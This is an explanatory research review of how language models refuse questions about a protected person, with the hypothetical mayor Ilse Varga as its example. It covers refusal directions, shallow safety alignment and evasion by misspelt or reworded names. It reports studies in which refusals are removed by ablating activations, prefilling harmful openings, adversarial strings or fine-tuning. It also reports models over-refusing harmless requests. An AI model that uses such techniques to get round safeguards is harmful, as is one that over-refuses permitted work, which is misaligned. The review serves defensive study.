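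An older approach trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about protected people. Liu and colleagues instead used 100 templates that include the name, such as "Sorry, I'm unable to discuss Darrell Hammond." Training minimises

*L* = −average of log *P*(refusal | question about a protected person) + *K*

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the refusal. The penalty *K* discourages changes in answers about other people. One version rewards the model for answering correctly about them, and the other penalises any departure from the original model's token probabilities.

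They also created training questions by swapping names. "What is Robert Burns's nationality?" became the same question about Hammond, with a refusal as the answer. For people outside the protected group, they swapped names in the same way but kept the original model's answer. Because similar questions then appear with both protected and unprotected names, the model has to use the name to decide whether to refuse.

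Liu and colleagues measured the results with two scores:

forget score = 1 − (accuracy on protected people after training ÷ accuracy before)

retain score = accuracy on other people after training ÷ accuracy before

| Answer the model learns to give | Penalty for changing other answers | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | None | 96.5% | 3.2% |
| Refusal with the name | None | 100.0% | 0.1% |
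| "I don't know" | Rewards correct answers | 89.7% | 60.6% |
| Refusal with the name | Rewards correct answers | 81.1% | 76.3% |
| "I don't know" | Keeps original probabilities | 96.2% | 52.0% |
| Refusal with the name | Keeps original probabilities | 93.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the model stopped giving correct answers about almost everyone. Including the name in the refusal helped when there was a penalty, presumably because the model learned more clearly whom to protect. But even the version with the best average of the two scores lost about a third of its accuracy on other people, which is severe over-blocking if most of the lost answers became refusals.

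The problem was worse when the list of protected people was short. When Liu and colleagues protected only 1% of the 466 people, the retain score fell to 28.5%. They had used no more training examples about other people than about protected people, so a short list also gave the model few examples of people it should answer questions about. A company that wants to protect one mayor should therefore train on many other people, including some with similar names.

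Another weakness of the forget score in cases like the mayor's is that it counts a wrong answer as a success. A model that falsely accused her of a new crime would score as well as one that declined to discuss her.

Later researchers have tried to make models unlearn everything about a person. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites earlier findings that many such methods still mainly suppress the specific facts in their training examples, and that the results depend heavily on which examples are chosen. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) aims to make the model give uncertain or empty answers to any question about a person such as Jackie Chan, however the user phrases it.

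### Two refusals that look alike

A model can therefore decline to discuss somebody whether or not it recognises them. It gives an ignorance refusal, such as "I have no information about this person", when it doesn't recognise the person, but it must recognise them to give a protective refusal, such as "I can't discuss Ilse Varga".

Let *r* be how strongly a wording activates the model's representation of the mayor. Suppose the model gives an ignorance refusal when *r* is below a threshold *u*, and a protective refusal when *r* is at or above a threshold *p*. A misspelling lowers *r*, so it should make ignorance refusals more likely and protective refusals less likely. If *p* is higher than *u*, then for values of *r* between them the model recognises the mayor well enough to answer but not well enough to protect her. "Ilsa Varga" might then cause a leak, while a badly garbled version would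 only get "I have no information". The smallest misspellings could therefore be the most dangerous, although real recognition probably doesn't reduce to one number.

Some indirect evidence supports the first half of the prediction. "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature, but that is only one example, and it does not measure refusals. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that a language model still detected personal details well in text with typos, scoring 0.869 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.659 and 0.522 for two conventional tools. In Haiku, the unfamiliar-name features activate when the model treats something as a name. A model would probably still treat "Ilsa Vargha" as a name, even if it did not connect that name with the mayor.

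The best evidence on whether misspellings break that connection comes from *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), by Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues. They asked 13 models 15,888 pairs of factual questions in which only the form of the subject's name changed, and checked whether both answers were right or both were wrong. Models were most consistent when the change was minor, such as a missing accent or full stop, and least consistent for aliases and abbreviations. Common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo, generally fell in between. So models often still recognise a misspelled name, and a protective refusal may well survive the misspelling.

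Whether a model recognises a misspelled name probably depends on how well known the person is. In the models whose training data Nishida and colleagues could examine, accuracy was higher for subjects that appeared more often under any name, even after controlling for how common the particular spelling was. The correlations were weak, but they suggest that a model would recognise a film star from a misspelled name more easily than a small-town mayor. A model that fails to recognise a name does not always decline to answer. One model correctly described Stan Coveleski as a baseball player but called "Stan Covaleski" an actor.

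There is no direct evidence that the refusal survives a misspelled name. Liu and colleagues tested new questions about protected people, not new spellings of their names. Their training may attach the refusal to the person, in which case it should survive any misspelling the model can still interpret, or to the particular tokens of the name, in which case a single changed letter could defeat it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's refusals of harmful requests draw on features for specific dangers, which feed into more general refusal features. Features for a protected person might feed into refusal in the same way, but nobody appears to have traced such a refusal inside a model.

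A direct test would have to count the refusals and record the reason for each. If "I can't discuss Ilse Varga" becomes "I have no information about Ilsa Vargha", both replies would be counted as refusals, even though the protection failed in the second. The test would also need misspelled names of people who are not on the list. A model that over-blocks as much as the one Liu and colleagues trained might refuse "Ilsa Vargha" only because it refuses so many names.

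## The direction in activation space that carries refusal

A model may recognise Ilse Varga and still answer questions about her, so a trained refusal also needs a step that turns recognition into refusal. Researchers have found that when a chat model is about to refuse, its activations shift in much the same direction whatever the request is about. They call this the refusal direction. The evidence in this section comes mostly from harmful requests, with some from political topics and none from a refusal tied to one person's name. If refusals about named people also use this direction, researchers could measure how close a reworded question comes to triggering one.

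### How researchers found the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a virus that destroys data, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for two benefits of going to college.

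They recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. The chat format adds these tokens, and they are the same for every request. Any difference between activations there must therefore come from what the model has computed about the instruction. At each layer and each of these positions, they subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

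Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being short commands in English, largely cancels out. The length of *r*, written |*r*|, shows how far apart the averages are. Dividing by the length leaves a unit vector, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction:

*r̂* = *r* ÷ |*r*|

The projection of an activation *x* onto this direction is a single number that shows how far *x* extends along it:

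*p* = *x* · *r̂*

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

This gave many candidate directions for each model. Arditi and colleagues tested them on 32 more instructions of each kind and chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most. They also required that adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions and that removing it barely changed the model's predictions on those instructions. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the words that begin a refusal, such as "I".

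They then changed the activations in two ways while the models ran. To remove the component along the direction, they computed

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*

at every layer and token. To add the direction, they computed *x*′ = *x* + *r* at the layer it came from.

### What happened when they removed or added it

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and almost none of 100 harmless ones. Removing the component along this direction from the models' activations sharply reduced refusals of the harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

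In an example close to the mayor's case, Llama 3 8B declined to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin, and replied that it could not defame a president "or any individual". With the component removed, it wrote the article. But the request named nobody, so the model was refusing defamation in general rather than protecting a particular person.

Arditi and colleagues also compared six of the models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model complied with, as judged by a classifier.

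| Model | Unchanged | Component removed | Component removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2 still refused most requests without the refusal direction when it had its usual system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. The same prompt made little difference in two Qwen models. So a system prompt can keep a model refusing without this direction, at least in some model families. If the company used a system prompt to keep its chatbot from discussing the mayor, the direction might explain only part of its refusals.

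Removing the component had little effect on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, where declining to answer is hard to separate from answering truthfully.

The method has two limits that matter for names. The researchers counted refusals by looking for 12 phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and used a second model to check whether the answers were harmful. "I have no information about Ilse Varga" contains none of the 12 phrases, so it would not count as a refusal. The researchers also say they do not know what the direction represents, and that it could stand for "harm" or "danger". If it does, a plain question about a mayor might not activate it unless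 training had linked her name to harm or danger.

### An invented example in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the calculation works. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that refused requests have an average activation of (2, 3) and answered requests an average of (2, −1). Then

*r* = (2, 3) − (2, −1) = (0, 4)

The length of *r* is 4, so *r̂* = (0, 1). The first component is 0 because the first number has the same average in both groups. The projection of any activation onto *r̂* is therefore its second number.

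Suppose also that the model refuses when the projection is above 1, halfway between the two averages. "Who is Ilse Varga?" produces the activation (1.5, 2.5), which projects to 2.5, so the model refuses. "Who is the mayor of Norhaven, the one in the bribery case?" produces (2.5, 0.4), which projects to 0.4, so the model answers, which is a leak.

Removing the component along *r* turns (1.5, 2.5) into (1.5, 0), and the model answers the question that names her. Adding *r* turns (2.5, 0.4) into (2.5, 4.4), and the model refuses the question that describes her.

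These interventions would work perfectly in the example even though the block on the mayor would still fail. They show that a high projection leads to a refusal, but not which questions produce a high projection. A real model also has no fixed cut-off that researchers can read off. It computes probabilities for the next token, and a refusal becomes more likely as the projection rises.

### Why one direction is not the whole account

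Later researchers have questioned whether there is only one such direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that refusal can depend on whole cones of directions. In two dimensions, a cone contains every combination

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂, with *a*₁ and *a*₂ not negative,

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are two different directions. Any direction inside the cone can control refusal. A measurement along one of them could therefore miss a refusal that depends on another.

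In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refused requests, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, questions too vague to answer, and questions that treat the model as human. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were only 0.4 to 0.6.

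Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. Gemma then refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse, but also at least 93% of the harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Those produced by the direction from questions that treat the model as human emphasized that Gemma was not human, while those produced by the directions from safety refusals referred to harm and the law.

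The results of removing directions are less clear. On a mixed set of requests, removing any one direction reversed between 0% and 14% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction built from all 11 sets reversed 81%. But Joad and colleagues also report that safety refusals collapse when they remove a safety direction alone. That result agrees better with Arditi and colleagues but is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% of refusals that removing one safety direction reversed in Gemma on the mixed set. The evidence that different refusals share a common part is stronger than any estimate of how much refusal remains after removing one direction.

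Son and colleagues compared the direction for refusals due to missing knowledge with the direction for safety refusals. The cosine similarity between the two peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. These figures are higher than those of Joad and colleagues, possibly because Son and colleagues used closely matched questions.

The overlap was lopsided, though. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals from activations was also right about 80–86% of the knowledge cases, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right about only 58–63% of the safety cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When Son and colleagues decoded the shared direction into words, it favoured "sorry" and "regret". Words such as "privacy" and "illegal" appeared only in the difference between the two kinds of refusal.

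The projection alone therefore cannot test a name block. A badly garbled "Ilse Varga" could also project to 2.5 because the model does not recognize the name.

A model can also represent the reason for refusing separately from the refusal. *Minionese* describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. By analogy, a model might recognise the mayor from a reworded question, and even represent her as protected, but still answer.

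### Scoring a whole vocabulary

If a refusal depends on what activates the direction, it should be possible to measure the effect of individual words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured this effect for 71,583 words. They first built a direction from words instead of whole requests. They appended a harm word such as "bomb" to a prompt, replaced it with a neutral word such as "garden", and recorded the difference in activations just before the answer. They then averaged these differences over 96 prompts and 24 word pairs.

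They then appended each word in the vocabulary to 48 harmless prompts that the model Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and computed

score(*w*) = average of (*p* with *w* appended − *p* without it) ÷ *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the projection over a larger set of such prompts. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. Words that set a style, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", scored lowest. Most words did very little: the median score was −0.09 and the highest was 1.05.

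The scores predict changes in refusals well. Zhang and colleagues appended 40 words from across the range of scores to new prompts, and the ranking of the words by score correlated at 0.92 with their ranking by change in refusals. In seven other models, each with its own scores, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

Zhang and colleagues report no scores for personal names. Their list consists of single lower-case words, so it may include some common surnames but could not include a full name such as "Ilse Varga". Of the words with extreme scores that they mention, "shakespearean" comes closest to naming a person. It makes refusals less likely, presumably because people use it to request a style.

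The full scores are public, so anyone could look up the surnames they include. But a score for "mayer" would cover everyone called Mayer. Reuter and Schulze found "Trump" among the strongest predictors of refusals in ChatGPT, but a score for that word would also cover the English verb. The scores come from adding each word to unrelated prompts, so they might miss a refusal that appears only when the question is about a particular person.

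The experiments on where the effect arises are more useful for understanding refusals about names. At the position of the harm word, the activations mostly reflected which word it was and barely predicted a refusal. The shared effect appeared just before the answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, components called MLPs, which process each token separately, contributed 73% of the shift along the direction, nearly all of it in the later layers. This resembles the route that Ferrando and colleagues traced for names, in that recognising a word and reacting to it are separate steps.

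Zhang and colleagues also took harmless requests that the models had refused and replaced one word with a milder synonym. This reduced refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points across the eight models. That range probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because a checking model classified only 61% of the new versions as the same request. On the versions that two checkers accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. A refusal can therefore depend partly on word choice even when the request stays the same. People's names also have near-synonyms, such as nicknames and titles, but the study did not test them.

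### Refusals on political topics

Political refusals are closer to the mayor's case than refusals of bomb-making requests are, because the questions are often harmless and the developer has chosen a subject to avoid. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried to remove political refusals from three Chinese Qwen models without affecting refusals of harmful requests. They had another model judge the answers, because Qwen often deflects a question with official-sounding text that contains no refusal phrase.

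Their most successful method adjusts the difference between the averages:

*v* = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ *r*

*r* is a weighted difference between the activations of refused and answered prompts, and Σ describes how much the activations of answered prompts vary in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which answered prompts already vary widely. The small term *λI* keeps the calculation stable. They rescaled *v* to length 1 and pushed the activations away from it at several layers.

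| Model | Political refusals, before → after | Refusals of harmful requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B, Thinking | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% |
| Qwen 4B, Thinking | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% |
| Qwen 4B, Instruct | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% |

The largest model kept its safety refusals while losing most of its political ones. García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that larger models separate kinds of refusal that smaller ones merge. This is plausible but rests on one large model and the best of eight configurations. The other seven left refusals of harmful requests at 81–92%. The change that removed most of the political refusals also lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions from 76.88% to 67.70%.

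The reverse experiment is more relevant to a company that wants to add a block. García-Ferrero and colleagues pushed the 80B model towards refusal and asked it about world politics, including whether the EU would be better off without Ursula von der Leyen as its president. Refusals rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect. When they tried to reach 100%, the model also refused most general prompts, an extreme case of over-blocking. The target in this experiment was all of politics. A single mayor is a much narrower target, and it is hard to see how such a push could block questions about her without also affecting questions about other mayors. The researchers suggest applying the push only when a prompt matches certain conditions, but the system would then again need a way to recognise her.

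Another method can find the features behind a topic-specific refusal without researchers specifying the topic. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a network to describe the activations of two models with one dictionary of features, some shared and some reserved for each model. They compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful answer when they weakened the feature and propaganda when they strengthened it.

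The feature appeared in all three training runs, each with a different random starting point, which suggests that it is not an accident of training. A similar feature appeared in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B and so provides little independent confirmation. The feature controls a range of official positions, so refusing is only one of its effects.

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce the protected texts but mostly made them up. Getting past a refusal therefore does not necessarily produce true information. If the model has few reliable facts about the mayor, someone who gets past the block on her may get the bribery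 story again.

### What activates the direction for a name

A shared direction can explain how a model expresses a refusal once something has triggered it. Whether a rewording works depends on the earlier computation. At any point in the model, the projection is a sum of contributions:

*p* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + …

Each *c* is the output of one attention head or MLP, projected onto *r̂*. For a protective refusal, some of these components would have to respond to the model's representation of the mayor by writing along the refusal direction. A reworded question could prevent this by not activating that representation, for example if it describes her instead of naming her and the model has not learned who governs Norhaven.

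It could also leave her recognisable but keep the request from activating the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen 1.8B when they appended a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals to harmful requests. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the request. With the string present, they attended to the string instead, and the projection onto the direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, although the harmful request itself was unchanged. This result comes from one string in one small model. Other influences may also act before the direction, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) argues that the role the model is playing is one of them. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that many languages share the direction. Even if they do,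 this would not help with Ильзе Варга unless the model connected that spelling with the mayor.

No published study appears to have measured the refusal direction for individual named people, but researchers could adapt the design of *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines how models respond when users disclose suicidal thoughts. It builds the direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and then tests whether the projection onto that direction predicts which disclosures a model refuses. A version for names would build the direction without requests about people, and then compare the projections for prompts that use the mayor's name, misspell it, describe her without naming her, or refer to someone else with the same name.

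A low projection for the description would still not show which step had failed. Researchers could test this by copying the activation from the last token of "Ilse Varga" into the question that only describes her, much as Che and Li did with common and rare names. If the model then refused, the description had probably failed to produce the right representation of the mayor. If it still answered, the problem would more likely be in the connection between that representation and the refusal.

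## Why refusal is mostly settled in the first output tokens

Safety training changes a model's behaviour mostly in the first few tokens of its answer, which researchers call shallow alignment. This matters for refusals about named people because an answer can begin harmlessly and only later reach the name or the false claim. Nearly all the evidence comes from refusals of harmful requests, not from refusals triggered by a name.

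### How the opening shapes the rest

Because each token a model picks depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is a product:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *P*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Once a model has written "I can't", the most likely next words are those that usually follow it in human writing, such as "help with that", and a full account of a bribery scandal becomes very unlikely to follow.

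Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much the opening of a reply matters. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. They then forced base models, which have had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

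| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

So a base model can already continue a refusal, and safety training only has to make it start one. Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started the chat models' answers with the first tokens of a harmful reply, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they lengthened the opening.

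### Measuring the change at each token

To find where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model on a fixed set of harmful answers. At each position *k*, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

*D*(*k*) = sum over all tokens *v* of *P*_chat(*v*) × log [*P*_chat(*v*) ÷ *P*_base(*v*)]

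Both probabilities are for the next token, given the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. If the two models' probabilities are identical, the divergence is zero.

Suppose the first token can only be "I", which starts a refusal, or "Ilse", which starts an answer. The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × log(4.5) + 0.1 × log(0.125), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. Twenty tokens later, the chat model might give two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 where the base model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, a divergence of only 0.005.

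In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat model and the base model was much higher in the first few tokens than later. So once the first few tokens of a harmful answer are in place, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

### Why training stops at the opening

Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has probability 0, so the model looks safe. But if the first token appears anyway, the model is certain to produce the rest.

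Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training tends towards this shortcut. People who write example replies rarely write ones that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it rarely receives a penalty for continuing a bad start.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push is 0.8 if *p* is 0.2, but only 0.01 if *p* is 0.99. After "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well, so most of the learning happens at the opening. Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but the probabilities they measured in two Llama models were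 nearer 0.5, so the explanation holds as a tendency rather than a strict law. They also found that an answer can turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal.

### Training on answers that recover

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to train the model on answers that start badly and then refuse. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B to minimise

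*L* = −0.2 × average of log *P*(refusal | request, first *k* tokens of the harmful answer) − 0.8 × average of log *P*(original answer | harmless request)

In half of the cases, *k* was 0, so the model learned to refuse at once. In the other half, *k* was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term discourages changes in harmless answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after this recovery training.

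| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request includes a string optimised to defeat refusals (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Researchers vary how the model samples its tokens (HEx-PHI requests) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training also made the model diverge more from the base model at later tokens. In the version published in 2025, Qi and colleagues caution that divergence does not show whether a change is for better or worse, so the tests above are better evidence of safety. The model's other abilities barely changed. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 46.3% to 46.6%.

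### Protecting the first tokens in later training

Further training can also remove a model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were in the first few output tokens.

Their second remedy limits how far those tokens can move. It multiplies the usual update for each token by a weight:

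*w* = 2 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*βd*))

Here *d* is the logarithm of the token's new probability minus the logarithm of its original probability, and *β* sets how strict the limit is. At the start, *d* is 0 and *w* is 1. Qi and colleagues set *β* to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become 2.7 times as likely (*d* = 1), its weight is 0.24 if it is one of the second to fifth tokens and 0.95 if it comes later.

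After full training on the harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 88.9% with the ordinary method and 4.6% with this one. Even training on harmless data for summarising conversations raised the rate to 23.4%, while the limit kept it at 3.2% with almost no loss in summary quality. The limit reduced performance more on mathematics problems, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) develops the same idea with a penalty on safety-related tokens.

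A company that has trained its chatbot to refuse questions about Ilse Varga could weaken that refusal without noticing if it later trains the chatbot on, say, customer-service conversations.

### Later attempts to deepen alignment

Newer models have the same weakness, and recovery training only partly fixes it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a harmful opening of 25 tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Models with Qi-style recovery training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens; the training had covered only 100.

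Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' own method leaves the model unchanged. At intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The model then writes up to 20 tokens as if starting a new reply, with its partial answer still in the context. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The method depends on the model's ability to refuse well at the start of a reply, and each copy gives it a new start.

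Other researchers have changed training so that it has more effect on later tokens in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. At tokens 20 to 100, its method increased the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the original study, said in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

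### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so whether it refuses can be settled at more points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open-weight models on harmful and borderline requests. For each request, the researchers generated five reasoning traces and five answers from each trace. They scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

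Answers varied much less when the reasoning was held fixed than when it differed, which would not happen if the outcome were settled before the reasoning began. In a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, fixing the reasoning lowered the average standard deviation for a request from 0.212 to 0.108. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined the outcome.

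Yamaguchi and colleagues then took requests for which different reasoning led to opposite outcomes, kept the reasoning up to a certain sentence and had each model rewrite the rest. In the Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. Reasoning can therefore move shallow alignment to the start of the reasoning instead of removing it. The difference between the models may come from training by imitation, but they also differ in size.

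One of the requests was for a false story about Donald Trump. The Llama model refused every time when its reasoning began by describing the user's request, and usually wrote the story when its reasoning began by taking on the task. This is the closest evidence about a named person, but because the request was openly for a fabrication, it does not show how a model would respond to a plain question about someone it had learned not to discuss.

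Reasoning can also help a refusal survive. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed one small model's activations away from the refusal direction. This reversed 39% of refusals with the original reasoning in place and 70% without it. But a refusal can still fail at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict refusals from activations. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted likelihood of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

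Recovery training works on reasoning too. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started some of a model's reasoning with unsafe text for harmful requests and with overcautious text for harmless ones. They rewarded the model for a good final answer, so it had to overcome the bad start. After this training, a Llama model gave safe answers 98.70% of the time when they planted unsafe reasoning in it, compared with 79.23% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also scored higher for helpfulness on the harmless XSTest prompts, at 91.87% compared with 78.00%. A company could adapt this to names by including requests about the swimming teacher in which the model's reasoning starts by mistaking her for the mayor.

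### When the name comes late in the answer

If a request contains "Ilse Varga", a model with a trained refusal can decline at once. If a user instead asks for a history of corruption in Norhaven, the model might write two harmless sentences about the town and its building contracts before it gets to Varga, the mayor. By then it has passed the tokens where safety training has the most effect, so it may well name her and repeat the bribery story. It could also repeat the story if the company blocks only the bribery claim and the model begins its answer to "Who is Ilse Varga?" with two sentences about her career.

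This is an inference from work on harmful requests. No published study appears to have tested refusals for names that first appear late in an answer. The training Liu and colleagues used for protected people supports the inference, because their example replies were refusals from the first word and so never taught the model to stop midway. But a name the model has just written becomes part of its input, and could trigger a refusal as a name in the question would. The percentages from Qi and colleagues do not apply here, because their openings were already harmful, while two sentences about Norhaven's building contracts are not.

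Some unlearning methods do train models to refuse partway through an answer. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) teaches a model to switch to a refusal after the first *i* tokens of its original answer. Half of the examples use *i* = 0, and in the rest the chance of each *i* is proportional to 1/*i*. For a 60-token answer, under 5% of the examples would switch after 40 tokens or more, so a model would get little training in stopping in the third sentence.

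*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains models that handle both images and text to avoid a person's name wherever it would appear in the output. Its training targets give zero probability to the first token of every listed alias, and to each later token only when the preceding part of the alias has just appeared. For "Ilse Varga", the model learns never to write the token "Il", and not to write "se" straight after it. This could also discourage other words that begin with the token "Il", and it would not stop a sentence that accuses "the mayor" without naming her.

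A filter that reads the whole answer would catch Ilse Varga's name in the third sentence. The repeated checks of Zhang, Estornell and colleagues might also catch it if the model had learned to refuse questions about her. A reasoning model might catch it sooner. If it mentions her while planning its history of Norhaven, it can refuse before the user sees any of the answer, provided that the refusal carries over from its reasoning.

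## Misspellings, rewordings and other languages

A user who misspells a name or writes it in another script still means the same person. A text filter compares letters while a model works with tokens, so a change that gets past one may not get past the other. The evidence on translation includes direct tests of refusals about real people, but the evidence on misspelling and style comes almost entirely from harmful requests.

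### How an altered name changes the tokens

Before a model processes text, software called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokeniser by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text. The tokeniser then applies these merges, in the same order, to users' text.

Suppose a tokeniser's merges include V + a, Va + r, g + a and h + a. It then splits "Varga" into "Var" and "ga", but splits "Vargha" into "Var", "g" and "ha", because the *h* separates the *g* from the last *a*. The Russian spelling uses different characters, so it needs its own merges.

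| Spelling | Possible tokens |
|---|---|
| Ilse Varga | Il, se, Var, ga |
| Ilsa Vargha | Il, sa, Var, g, ha |
| Ильзе Варга | Иль, зе, Вар, га |

The model starts with a separate list of numbers for each token, and the numbers for "ga" need not resemble those for "g" and "ha". The model can connect the two spellings only if it learned to in training, for example from the many misspelled names in ordinary web pages.

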